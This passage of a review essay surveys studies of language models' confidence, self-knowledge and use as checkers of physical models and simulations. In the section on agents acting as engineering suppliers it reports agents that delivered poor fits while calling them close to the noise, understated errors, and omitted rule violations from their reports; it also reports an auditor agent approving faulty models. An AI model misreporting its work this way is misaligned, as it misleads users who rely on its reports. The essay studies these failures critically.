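Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tested the situation in the last row. They wrote four versions of each of 155 physics problems, changing only a detail that a computer algebra program confirmed has no effect on the answer. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and mentions a laboratory floor of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it gave to that answer was 2.8 times as high with the smallest floor as with the largest.

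To score a problem, the researchers took the largest drop in the logarithm of the right answer's probability:

$$S = \max_{j}\,\bigl[\ln p_1 - \ln p_j\bigr]$$

where $p_1$ is the probability in the first version and $p_j$ the probability in one of the other three. They called a problem sensitive if $S$ was at least 0.5, which means that the probability fell by a factor of 1.65 or more. Of the 140 problems they scored, 70 were sensitive for Qwen and 32 for Llama-3.1-8B. The two models shared 25 of these, compared with 16 expected by chance, so some problems affect both.

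Irrelevant numbers are most misleading when they could pass for the answer. One problem asks for the torque on a wrench, which is 6.928 newton-metres, and mentions the torque on a second, unconnected wrench. When the second torque was 6.9, Qwen answered 6.84. With the other three values, it answered 13.86, 8 and 8. It had apparently taken its answer from the irrelevant number instead of calculating it. Of the problems with an irrelevant number in the same unit as the answer, 53% were sensitive, compared with 34% of those with other irrelevant quantities.

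The score does not always measure confidence as a user would understand it. In the wrench problem, the probability of the exact right answer fell by a factor of more than 20,000, but it was only about 10⁻²⁰ to begin with. Qwen was wrong in all four versions, so this probability is weak evidence of its confidence in its own answers. The kinetic energy problem is better evidence, because Qwen answered it correctly each time. The score also counts any drop, whatever its cause. If the logarithms of the probabilities varied at random between versions with a standard deviation of about 0.6, half the problems would pass the threshold. The 50% figure therefore shows that Qwen's probabilities are unstable, but not that Qwen takes a shortcut on half the problems.

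Mishra and colleagues then trained a probe on Qwen's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether a problem would be sensitive. It had an AUROC of 0.76. A classifier that used only the uncertainty of Qwen's next token scored 0.73, and the difference could be due to chance. A probe trained to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly scored 0.77 when used to predict sensitivity, so much of the signal may come from hard problems making the model unstable. The sensitivity probe still scored 0.74 after the researchers removed the part of its output that correctness could explain.

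There is no good evidence that the probe would work on unfamiliar physics. When the researchers held out whole areas of physics, it scored 0.75, but probes trained on randomly shuffled labels averaged 0.73 in the same test. The probe mostly responds to the type of problem. It often gives high scores to problems that resemble sensitive ones but contain no number close to the answer.

To look for a cause, the researchers switched off four attention heads in one layer of Qwen. Attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers then measured the share of the drop that this removed on 20 strongly sensitive problems, where 1 would mean that the drop had disappeared. The average was 1.87, nearly all of it due to a single head, while random changes of the same size averaged 0.02. Replacing the model's entire internal state at the end of the prompt removed only 11%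 of the drop.

Mishra and colleagues describe the sensitivity as cancelled, but a value of 1.87 means it was reversed. A drop of 2 in the logarithm would become a rise of about 1.7, so the probability would still depend on the irrelevant number. The experiment does show that one head strongly influences this dependence in Qwen. The same method gave no reliable effect in Llama or in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. All three models are small or old compared with the best models of late 2026, which may be much less sensitive.

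### Predictions in invented worlds

Stronger models can also fall back on ordinary physics. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (July 2026), Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three worlds with different laws. In the first, force determines speed. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavy things fall faster. In the third, called Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. The models read ten or twelve observations in everyday language, such as a spring's swing shrinking from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds. They ran no experiments, unlike the models in DiscoverPhysics.

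Each model worked out rules from the observations, restated them so that someone else could apply them, used them to predict new situations, and then checked its work for errors. Every step ran in a new session that received only the text of the earlier steps. Each model made five attempts per world.

| | Numerical predictions with a ratio from ordinary physics | Attempts containing an error | Reviews of those attempts that reported no error |
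|---|---|---|---|
| Force sets speed | 0 of 45 | 6 of 15 | 5 of 6 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | Mostly not numerical | 9 of 15 | 7 of 9 |
| Decay World | 23 of 60 | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

In Decay World, all 23 of the models' faulty predictions had the right direction of change but the wrong size, most often because the model assumed that energy was the quantity that decayed. Suppose a disc slides at 10 m/s on a perfectly smooth surface and its speed falls by 1% per second. After 100 seconds, it moves at 3.7 m/s. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a model that applies the 1% loss to energy instead gets about 6 m/s. A reader who checked only that the disc slows down would accept this answer.

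Some of the 23 predictions may be defensible, because the rule cannot hold for every measurable quantity at once. If the angle of a pendulum's swing shrinks by 1%, the height it rises to shrinks by about 2%, since the height grows with the square of the angle. A model's prediction therefore depends on which quantity it applies the rule to, and the observations may not show which quantity is right for every new situation.

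The result for the first world shows that models can use an unfamiliar law. None of the 45 numerical predictions combined the right direction with the ratio from ordinary physics. So unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the errors in Decay World, where one rule applies to springs, heat, spinning tops and orbits.

Across the three worlds, the models reported no error when reviewing 22 of the 30 attempts that contained one. That is poor, but it doesn't show what their confidence was based on. A model that has mistaken energy for the quantity that decays will find its calculation correct even if it checks the physics carefully. Some errors were breaches of a vocabulary rule, such as calling a body "denser" when the instructions banned density. Zhang doesn't report how often the models reported errors in sound attempts, so we can't tell whether their reviews distinguished good attempts from bad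 ones.

### Correct laws and supported claims

A scientist exploring a new system has to judge both what the law is and how much the experiments have established. The LongChang benchmark (October 2026) scores these two judgments separately. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models in a simulated room containing balls and boxes. In 14 versions of the room, one law differed from ordinary physics. For example, heavier objects might fall more slowly. The models could push and throw objects or build instruments for up to 100 turns, but nobody told them that a law had changed or asked them to look for a change.

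Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded the final reports. A report's law is correct if it identifies the altered law, the objects it affects and the conditions under which it acts. A report is supported if recorded experiments justify everything it claims, at the certainty with which it claims it. A report can be supported without containing the law, because it may describe only ordinary observations or part of the effect. The published percentages correspond to 42 reports per model:

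| | Law correct | All claims supported | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 41 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The second column counts all supported reports, including those that did not identify the law. Of GPT-6 Astra's 41 supported reports, 34 did not identify it. In one of these, the model had shown that the red balls it tested attract each other, but not how the attraction depends on distance or whether other red balls behave the same way.

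Claude Opus 5 found almost as many correct laws, but none of its reports passed the test of support. One overstated claim is enough to fail a report, so these failures don't show that its experiments were worthless. Claude Opus 5 explored for 86 turns on average and GPT-6 Astra for 39, so Claude's reports may have contained more claims that could fail. The five models that averaged more than 80 turns had one supported report among them. The grader also comes from the same developer as GPT-6 Astra, which might have helped that model.

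GPT-6 Astra's results are the best evidence here that a language model can limit its claims to what it has measured, though the instructions encouraged this by telling the models to preserve their uncertainty and mark untested assumptions. The model was worse at judging when its work was finished. It stopped after about 40 turns whether the limit was 100 or 500, sometimes with questions still open, and it found no more laws with the longer limit. A hint that a law might have changed, along with a clue about each room, raised the share of reports with a correct and supported law from 17% to 29%.

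Other models missed the sign that something was unfamiliar. In one room, a constant force drives a red ball north but pauses after any push. When the ball started moving by itself, GPT-6 Astra dropped its planned test to investigate, while Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and continued with its plan. Models also often made the opposite mistake. In a room with ordinary physics, the grader rejected 13 of 36 reports for claiming a changed law or giving an unsupported explanation.

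### Predicting an answer and knowing that it is right

A model's self-assessment would be especially valuable if it drew on internal information that outside observers cannot see. Researchers can test whether it does by asking a second model to make the same judgement about the first.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, found that language models predicted their own behaviour better than another model did. They trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to predict features of its own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, without writing the reply first. They also trained GPT-4o on the same records of Llama's replies. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time,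 and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time, so general ability can't explain the difference.

When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour through further training, its predictions matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour, even though they had not retrained it to predict itself. But the models struggled to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its own answer helps others predict its behaviour more than another model's explanation of the same answer does.

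Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its reply internally and then reads the feature from that simulation. This requires no knowledge of whether the reply is true. A model that always ignores air resistance could correctly predict that it will answer 44.3 m/s for the falling ball, but an observer who knows about air resistance would be better able to judge whether that answer is right.

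Experiments on correctness mostly support this distinction. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B learned to predict from a question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly, and both were right about 69% of the time. When they could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did. Qwen also answered more of the questions correctly (72% compared with 66%), so knowing the subject helped more than having written the answers.

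In the same study, predictions improved when the predictor saw the question, improved further when it also saw the chosen answer, and improved again when it saw the full response. The researchers attribute the last gain to phrasing, which would support the idea that confidence depends on how an answer is worded. But the responses averaged about 200 tokens and often included working, so the predictor could also have gained by spotting mistakes in the reasoning. A predictor trained on multiple-choice questions ranked answers to trivia questions as well as one trained on trivia, but its calibration error was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Training examples from the new subject removed most of the extra error, but nobody has such examples for a truly new kind of physical problem.

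Pooling outside judgements can work even better. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared a model's judgement of whether it would succeed with the combined judgement of many models. The combined judgement predicted success more accurately in all but one case, where the two were nearly equal.

Factual questions are an exception. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model was correct from either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Overall, both kinds of probe did about equally well. On questions where the models gave conflicting answers, probes using a model's own activations did better for factual knowledge but not for mathematics. A plausible reason is that activations can show whether a model has stored a fact, whereas a calculation can still go wrong at a later step.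 Binder and colleagues also point out that Anthropic's 2022 study of self-knowledge found some evidence that a model was better calibrated about its own knowledge than a second model was. Models may therefore have some inside knowledge of whether they are correct, but the evidence for it is weakest where they have to calculate an answer, as they do for most new physical predictions.

A signal of whether an answer is correct can be useful even if it isn't private to the model. *LLM Microscope* (2025) predicted correctness with about 75% accuracy from the activations at the first output token, while the confidence the model stated when asked was poorly calibrated. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, tested whether models act on such a signal by letting them either answer a question or pass it to a teammate. A score of 1 meant that a model kept exactly the questions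 it could answer, and 0 meant that its choices were unrelated to its ability. Most models scored above zero, but none above 0.32. Surface cues, such as the length of the question, may account for part of these scores. The models also responded to signs of difficulty that did not predict their own accuracy.

### Missing data or missing ability

When a model's confidence is low, the user needs to know why. If a question about corrosion omits how the laboratory purified the salt, the user should find that out. If the question is complete but too hard for the model, the user should use a better tool.

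In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models can make this distinction on more than 3,500 questions from general knowledge and mathematics. A model could answer, reply that the question lacked information, or reply that the question was beyond its ability. The table shows the results for mathematics. The last two columns are F1 scores out of 100, which combine how often a model gives a reply when it should with how often it is right when it gives that reply.

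| | Right answers | Recognising missing data | Recognising missing ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 52.4% | 76.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 80.4% | 62.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.9% | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 80.0% | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning first | 76.6% | 60.2 | 89.5 |

The reasoning version of the largest Qwen model never correctly recognised that a problem was beyond its ability. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on hard problems teaches models to expect a solution, so when they fail to find one, they conclude that the question is at fault. This is not inevitable, because GPT-5 mini also reasons before answering and had the highest score for recognising its own limits.

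Surface features of the questions may have helped the models. The incomplete mathematics problems are altered school and competition exercises, while the complete ones come from the much harder Mathematical Olympiad. A model could do fairly well by attributing its uncertainty to missing data when a problem looks easy and to its own limited ability when it looks hard. Among the general knowledge questions, one without an objective answer is about what people born deaf hear when they think. Its subject alone distinguishes it from a question that requires several facts from the web.

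Ren and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters by rewarding it for right answers and for correctly naming the source of its uncertainty. Its score for recognising when it lacked the ability to answer rose from 23 to 54 in mathematics and from 8 to 21 in general knowledge, which the training did not cover. The model answered at least as many questions correctly as before.

Missing information can be harder to notice in a physical question than in a mathematics problem, because nothing in the wording shows the omission. A mathematics problem without one of its numbers usually cannot be solved, but a request for the corrosion rate of an alloy in molten salt at 700 °C reads as complete, and a model can always produce a number. To notice that the request leaves out the salt's impurities, the model has to know that they affect the corrosion rate and apply that knowledge to the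 question.

### The comparison with human experts

A defender of language models can reply that human experts also judge by familiarity. An aerodynamicist trusts a prediction more when the wing resembles earlier wings than when its shape is unusual, often before checking any equation. This is reasonable because predictions about unfamiliar cases tend to have larger errors. If a language model's confidence followed familiarity, it could likewise help a user decide which predictions to check first.

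The reply shows that familiarity can be a useful guide, but not that a language model's sense of familiarity is as good as an expert's. Experts can learn which familiar-looking cases are deceptive because they see some of their predictions fail, whereas language models usually don't see theirs fail. In *SciPredict*, experts' feasibility ratings were also much more informative than the models' ratings.

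Experts can also be wrong when a problem looks familiar but involves a new mechanism, so the comparison doesn't help identify those cases. The error bars of a Gaussian process already reflect one kind of familiarity. A language model can compare a new problem with far more past cases. But if its confidence reflects only resemblance to those cases, it will, like a Gaussian process, be confident about a problem that looks like them and follows a different law.

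## Language models as checkers of physical models

Besides stating its confidence in an answer, a language model can choose and run a test that any correct answer must pass. For the motor simulation that creates energy, the test is to compare the power entering the coupling with the power leaving it. The two differ by a factor of 1.9, and that result does not depend on who does the calculation or how confident the language model was in the simulation.

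A user can also ask a language model for its opinion on whether an equation is plausible or whether a program would pass a test. That opinion can be wrong in the same ways as the model's stated confidence.

### Scoring equations for plausibility

Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Open Hypothesis Learning from Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy Experiments*, used a language model to choose between equations. Their microscope applies a voltage pulse through a sharp tip to a film of ferroelectric material, whose electric polarisation can be reversed. The pulse reverses the polarisation in a small spot, and the researchers wanted a formula for the spot's radius $r$ in terms of the voltage $V$ and the pulse's duration $t$. Symbolic regression generated formulas from the measurements, and the language model Gemini scored each from 0 to 10 for physical plausibility. The formula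 with the highest score then guided the choice of the next measurements.

After 55 measurements, the candidates included

$$r = 0.0067\,V \qquad\text{and}\qquad r = V\,(0.0008\ln t + 0.0078)$$

The regression program selected the first formula by its own criterion, which weighs accuracy against simplicity. Gemini gave that formula 2 out of 10 because it omits the pulse's duration, and gave the second 8 out of 10. The second formula predicts that a 10-second pulse makes a spot 2.3 times as wide as a 0.01-second pulse at the same voltage. Gemini matched this slow growth to a known mechanism, in which the edge of the spot moves outwards more and more slowly as the tip's electric field weakens.

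These scores are weak evidence of independent physical judgement. The prompt included a rule that any formula missing either variable should score at most 2, which a short program could have applied. It also included another language model's uncorrected summary of known growth laws, including logarithmic growth.

Slautin and colleagues also tested the chosen formulas on measurements made after each choice. On average, the formulas Gemini chose predicted these measurements about as well as the best-fitting formulas and had less variable errors. The later measurements were not a random sample. The researchers describe the score as a heuristic, not a proof, and suggest replacing some of the rules with formal tests, such as a check of units.

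### Nine constraints on a material model

Engineers use material models to calculate the forces inside a material from how far it is stretched or sheared. In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) had one language-model agent write such models as small neural networks, fitted to measurements of brain tissue, rubber and pig skin. A second agent, running on the same language model, checked the code against nine constraints and sent it back with objections.

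| Constraint | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic consistency | Deforming the material and bringing it back neither creates nor destroys energy |
| Stress symmetry | Internal forces do not set a piece of the material spinning |
| Objectivity | Turning the deformed sample as a whole does not change its stored energy |
| Material symmetry | Equivalent directions in the material respond in the same way |
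| Polyconvexity | The stored energy has a mathematical shape that keeps the material stable |
| Growth condition | Squeezing the volume to zero or expanding it without limit takes infinite energy |
| Energy normalisation | The undeformed material stores no energy |
| Stress normalisation | The undeformed material has no internal stress |
| Non-negative energy | No deformation makes the stored energy negative |

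The first constraint shows how a numerical test works. Suppose a model describes a square sheet that someone can pull in two directions. Let $x$ and $y$ be the extensions in millimetres, and let the model give the forces in newtons as

$$F_x = 10x + 2y, \qquad F_y = 3x + 10y$$

The person stretches the sheet by 1 mm in the $x$ direction and then by 1 mm in the $y$ direction, releases $x$, and finally releases $y$. The work done in each step, in millijoules, is

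$$5 + 8 - 7 - 5 = 1$$

The sheet is back in its original shape, but the person has put in 1 mJ more than came out. If the person reverses the order of the steps, the sheet gives out a net 1 mJ each cycle and could drive a machine forever. The net work is zero only if the 2 and the 3 in the formulas are equal, much as conservation of energy makes the two motor constants equal. Experiments that pull the sheet in one direction at a time, and record only the force in that direction, can't reveal the fault because neither number affects the measurements.

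The test by Tacke and colleagues divides the net work by the total work done in all the steps, ignoring signs. Here that ratio is 1/25, or 4%, and the test allows only 1% for numerical error, so the model fails. They ran such tests over many deformations and used the results to judge both agents. A failed test proves a violation, but a model that passes could still violate the constraint in a deformation they didn't try. The tests assume that the materials cannot change volume, so the growth condition holds automatically and only eight constraints need testing.

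### How often the auditor was wrong

Each set-up produced 120 models. The first column of figures below gives the share of delivered models that passed every numerical test. The other two columns cover only an artificial rubber dataset, with 30 models per set-up. For the last column, the instructions named the constraints without explaining them.

| | All four datasets | Artificial rubber | Artificial rubber, constraints only named |
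|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no auditor | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| With auditor | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| With auditor that can run the tests | 93% | 97% | 90% |
| Kimi K2.5, no auditor | 47% | 47% | 0% |
| With auditor | 60% | 57% | 30% |
| With auditor that can run the tests | 83% | 87% | 77% |

The auditor raised the pass rate from 90% to 95% with Opus and from 47% to 60% with Kimi. The gain with Opus is about six models out of 120, which could be due to chance. Both language models are several months old, and newer ones may write and audit better.

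The Opus auditor's verdicts carried almost no information about which models were faulty. Of the models it approved, 5% violated a constraint. Of a random sample of those it rejected, 97% satisfied every constraint, so a rejected model was at least as likely to be sound as an approved one. Caution helps only if rejected models are faulty more often than approved ones, so these figures don't support Tacke and colleagues' view that this auditor is usefully cautious. The Kimi auditor was more lenient, and its verdicts were more informative. Of the models it approved, 40% were faulty, and of those it rejected, 37% were sound.

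In another set-up, the auditors could run the numerical tests but were told to do so only when uncertain. Kimi ran either all the tests or none, and its pass rate rose to 83%. Opus usually ran one or two. In a handful of cases, Opus was wrongly confident that a model met a constraint, so it skipped the test that would have shown the violation. When a language model decides which tests to run, their usefulness still depends on how well it judges its own uncertainty.

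The 0% in the table shows how an auditor can make things worse. When the Opus auditor was given no explanations of the constraints, it often objected to models that satisfied every constraint, for example because it doubted the growth condition. The writing agent responded by adding a term that depends on the material's volume. That term broke material symmetry in all 30 delivered models, and the auditor approved every one.

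The fault may have mattered less than one would think from the score. The term depends on the ratio of deformed to original volume, which is always 1 in these materials. It can fail the symmetry test only for mirror images, where the formula for the ratio gives −1, and it should not change the predicted forces. Still, both agents missed a violation of a constraint on their own list, and the pass rate returned to 90% when the auditor could run the tests.

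A model can satisfy every constraint and still predict badly. Opus's best model of brain tissue satisfied them all but explained only 45% of the variation in stress when the tissue was pulled. A model that human experts built on different measures of deformation explained 96%.

### Checks on simulation code

Some of the most useful checks on a simulation take one line of arithmetic. In a common method for simulating waves, the wave must not cross more than one grid cell per time step, or the errors grow indefinitely. For sound at 340 m/s and cells 1 cm wide, the step can be at most 0.01/340 seconds, or about 29 microseconds. A program can enforce this limit without judging the simulation's results.

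*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) proposes a judge agent that applies such checks automatically. One agent turns the user's request into a specification of the equations, boundary conditions and required accuracy, and another writes and runs the code. Before the run, the judge checks the units, whether the problem has a single stable solution, and whether the numerical method will converge on it. After the run, it checks the results against conservation laws, symmetries and physical limits.

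In the study, a silent failure is a wrong answer that the system returns without a warning. Across 134 test cases, the system failed silently in 56 (42%) without the judge, eight (6%) with only the checks before the run, and two (1.5%) with all the checks. On 72 problems from 12 outside scientists, its success rate was 89% with the judge and 53% without it.

The 1.5% is uncertain because there were only two failures in 134 cases, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%. In addition, 12 of the cases were problems Yang had used to design the checks. Yang is the sole author and works for the company that develops the system, although an independent coordinator managed the test with outside scientists.

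Both remaining failures occurred on problems with more than one solution. In such problems, a simulation can satisfy the equations and conserve energy while giving the wrong result. For example, the equations allow a straight column to stay straight beyond the load at which a real column buckles. Yang proposes ways to detect such cases, including repeated runs with slightly different inputs, but has not tested them.

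The judge's error limits also apply only to the equations in the specification, which a language model writes. The language model wrote the wrong equations for four of 20 deliberately difficult requests. The paper reports in one place that the judge caught all four, and in another that it caught 75%. The errors the judge caught involved inconsistent units or impossible constants. A specification that omits air resistance has neither problem, so the judge could miss the omission.

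### When an agent has the numbers and delivers anyway

A check helps only if someone acts on the result. In the study that produced the energy-creating motor, Frochte and Schmidt had 16 language models act as an engineering supplier. Each model received the description, the measurements, and the noise level of every sensor. It had one attempt, without feedback, to build a simulation from a standard component library, fit the constants, and deliver the file with a report. Four of the devices were simulated, including the electric drive, and the fifth was a real electromagnet.

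To decide whether a simulation was good enough, the researchers divided the typical gap between its curves and the measurements by the sensor noise. A perfect simulation has a ratio of about 1. They accepted ratios up to $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, which allows the simulation an error as large as the noise, because noise $\sigma$ and an independent error $b$ combine as

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + b^2}$$

Seven of the language models never reached this level and dropped out. The other nine made 138 attempts on the simulated devices, of which 80 succeeded and 58 failed:

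| Reason for failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The file did not run or broke the rules on components | 11 |
| The file did not contain the fitted constants | 2 |
| The fit missed the threshold on the data used for fitting | 39 |
| The fit missed the threshold only on the validation experiment | 6 |

The agents could have noticed the 39 poor fits themselves by dividing the gap by the noise level, since the task description included the noise level and the agents had to report the gap. The median ratio for these fits was 3.6. For the sled, one of the devices, the position sensor had 2 mm of noise, so a ratio of 3.6 means a typical gap of 7.2 mm.

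In 23 of the 39 cases, the agent reported a gap larger than the noise or a limitation of the simulation's structure but delivered the file anyway. In ten others, it described the fit as close to the noise, although its own numbers showed otherwise. In four, it gave the numbers without comment, in one it gave errors smaller than the researchers measured, and one run ended before the agent had finished. The task did not state the threshold, so some agents may have treated a reported shortfall as acceptable.

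Agents did better when the instructions stated the threshold. Frochte and Schmidt repeated three combinations of language model and device that had often failed. With the original instructions, none of nine new attempts succeeded. With the threshold stated, 13 of 24 did, and no report described a fit above the threshold as close to the noise. The successful agents could tell from the threshold that something was wrong, but they still had to find and correct a mistake in how they fed the measured input into the simulation. Because the researchers chose combinations that had done badly, the benefit is probably smaller for others.

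The reports were less reliable about other faults. Six simulations of the electric drive matched the measurements but broke the rules on components, and none of the six reports mentioned this. A report for another device listed constants within 0.1% of the true values, but the delivered file still contained the starting guesses and had an error 750 times the noise. The researchers found these problems by examining the files.

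They also compared the electrical and mechanical power in all 68 simulations that contained a motor coupling. Only the motor that creates energy failed this test. Of the other 67 simulations, 64 used the library's coupling, in which the two powers are equal by construction. The one failure shows that the test can catch an error that measurements miss, but it doesn't show how common such errors are.

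### Shared blind spots

A checker with only the author's knowledge may miss the same errors as the author. In the material study, for instance, the same language model wrote the faulty term and approved it.

Using a different language model as the checker helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, instead of the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error if the key is wrong.

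Different kinds of checker can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated grader and found that the language models also made nearly all of that grader's confident errors. The study could not determine whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human graders.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often a second model fails to catch an error. If two models accept a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

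$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1%. Using one method of reading the models' activations, Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family. At that correlation, both would accept 4.2%. Choosing the second model from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the share to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower the share to 2.0%, so greater accuracy helps more here than choosing models from different families. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments with 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

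In a physical example from the supplier study, many agents connected the recorded input values with straight lines, which turns a sudden push into a gradual one. On the sled, eight attempts by language models from four developers used this method and got almost the same wrong mass, about 2.5% too low. Their agreement would have reassured a user who compared the answers, but dividing the gap by the noise shows that all eight are wrong.

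Numerical tests are the best reply to the objection that language models may all make the same error. They can catch such an error because their results depend on the simulation and the measurements, not on the language models' judgments. Running every test on a fixed list also keeps the choice of tests from depending on how uncertain a language model is. The checks can take a small share of the running time, averaging 12% in Yang's system.

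Someone still has to choose the right test. A simulation of a ball falling 100 m without air resistance passes an energy test, because its impact speed of 44.3 m/s corresponds to a kinetic energy of 981 joules per kilogram, exactly what gravity supplies over that height. The real ball loses some of that energy to the air and lands with 564 joules per kilogram. Testing the simulation on a very high drop would reveal the omission. A language model may well have learned about that test, but if it has overlooked air resistance in the simulation, it may also overlook the need for the test.
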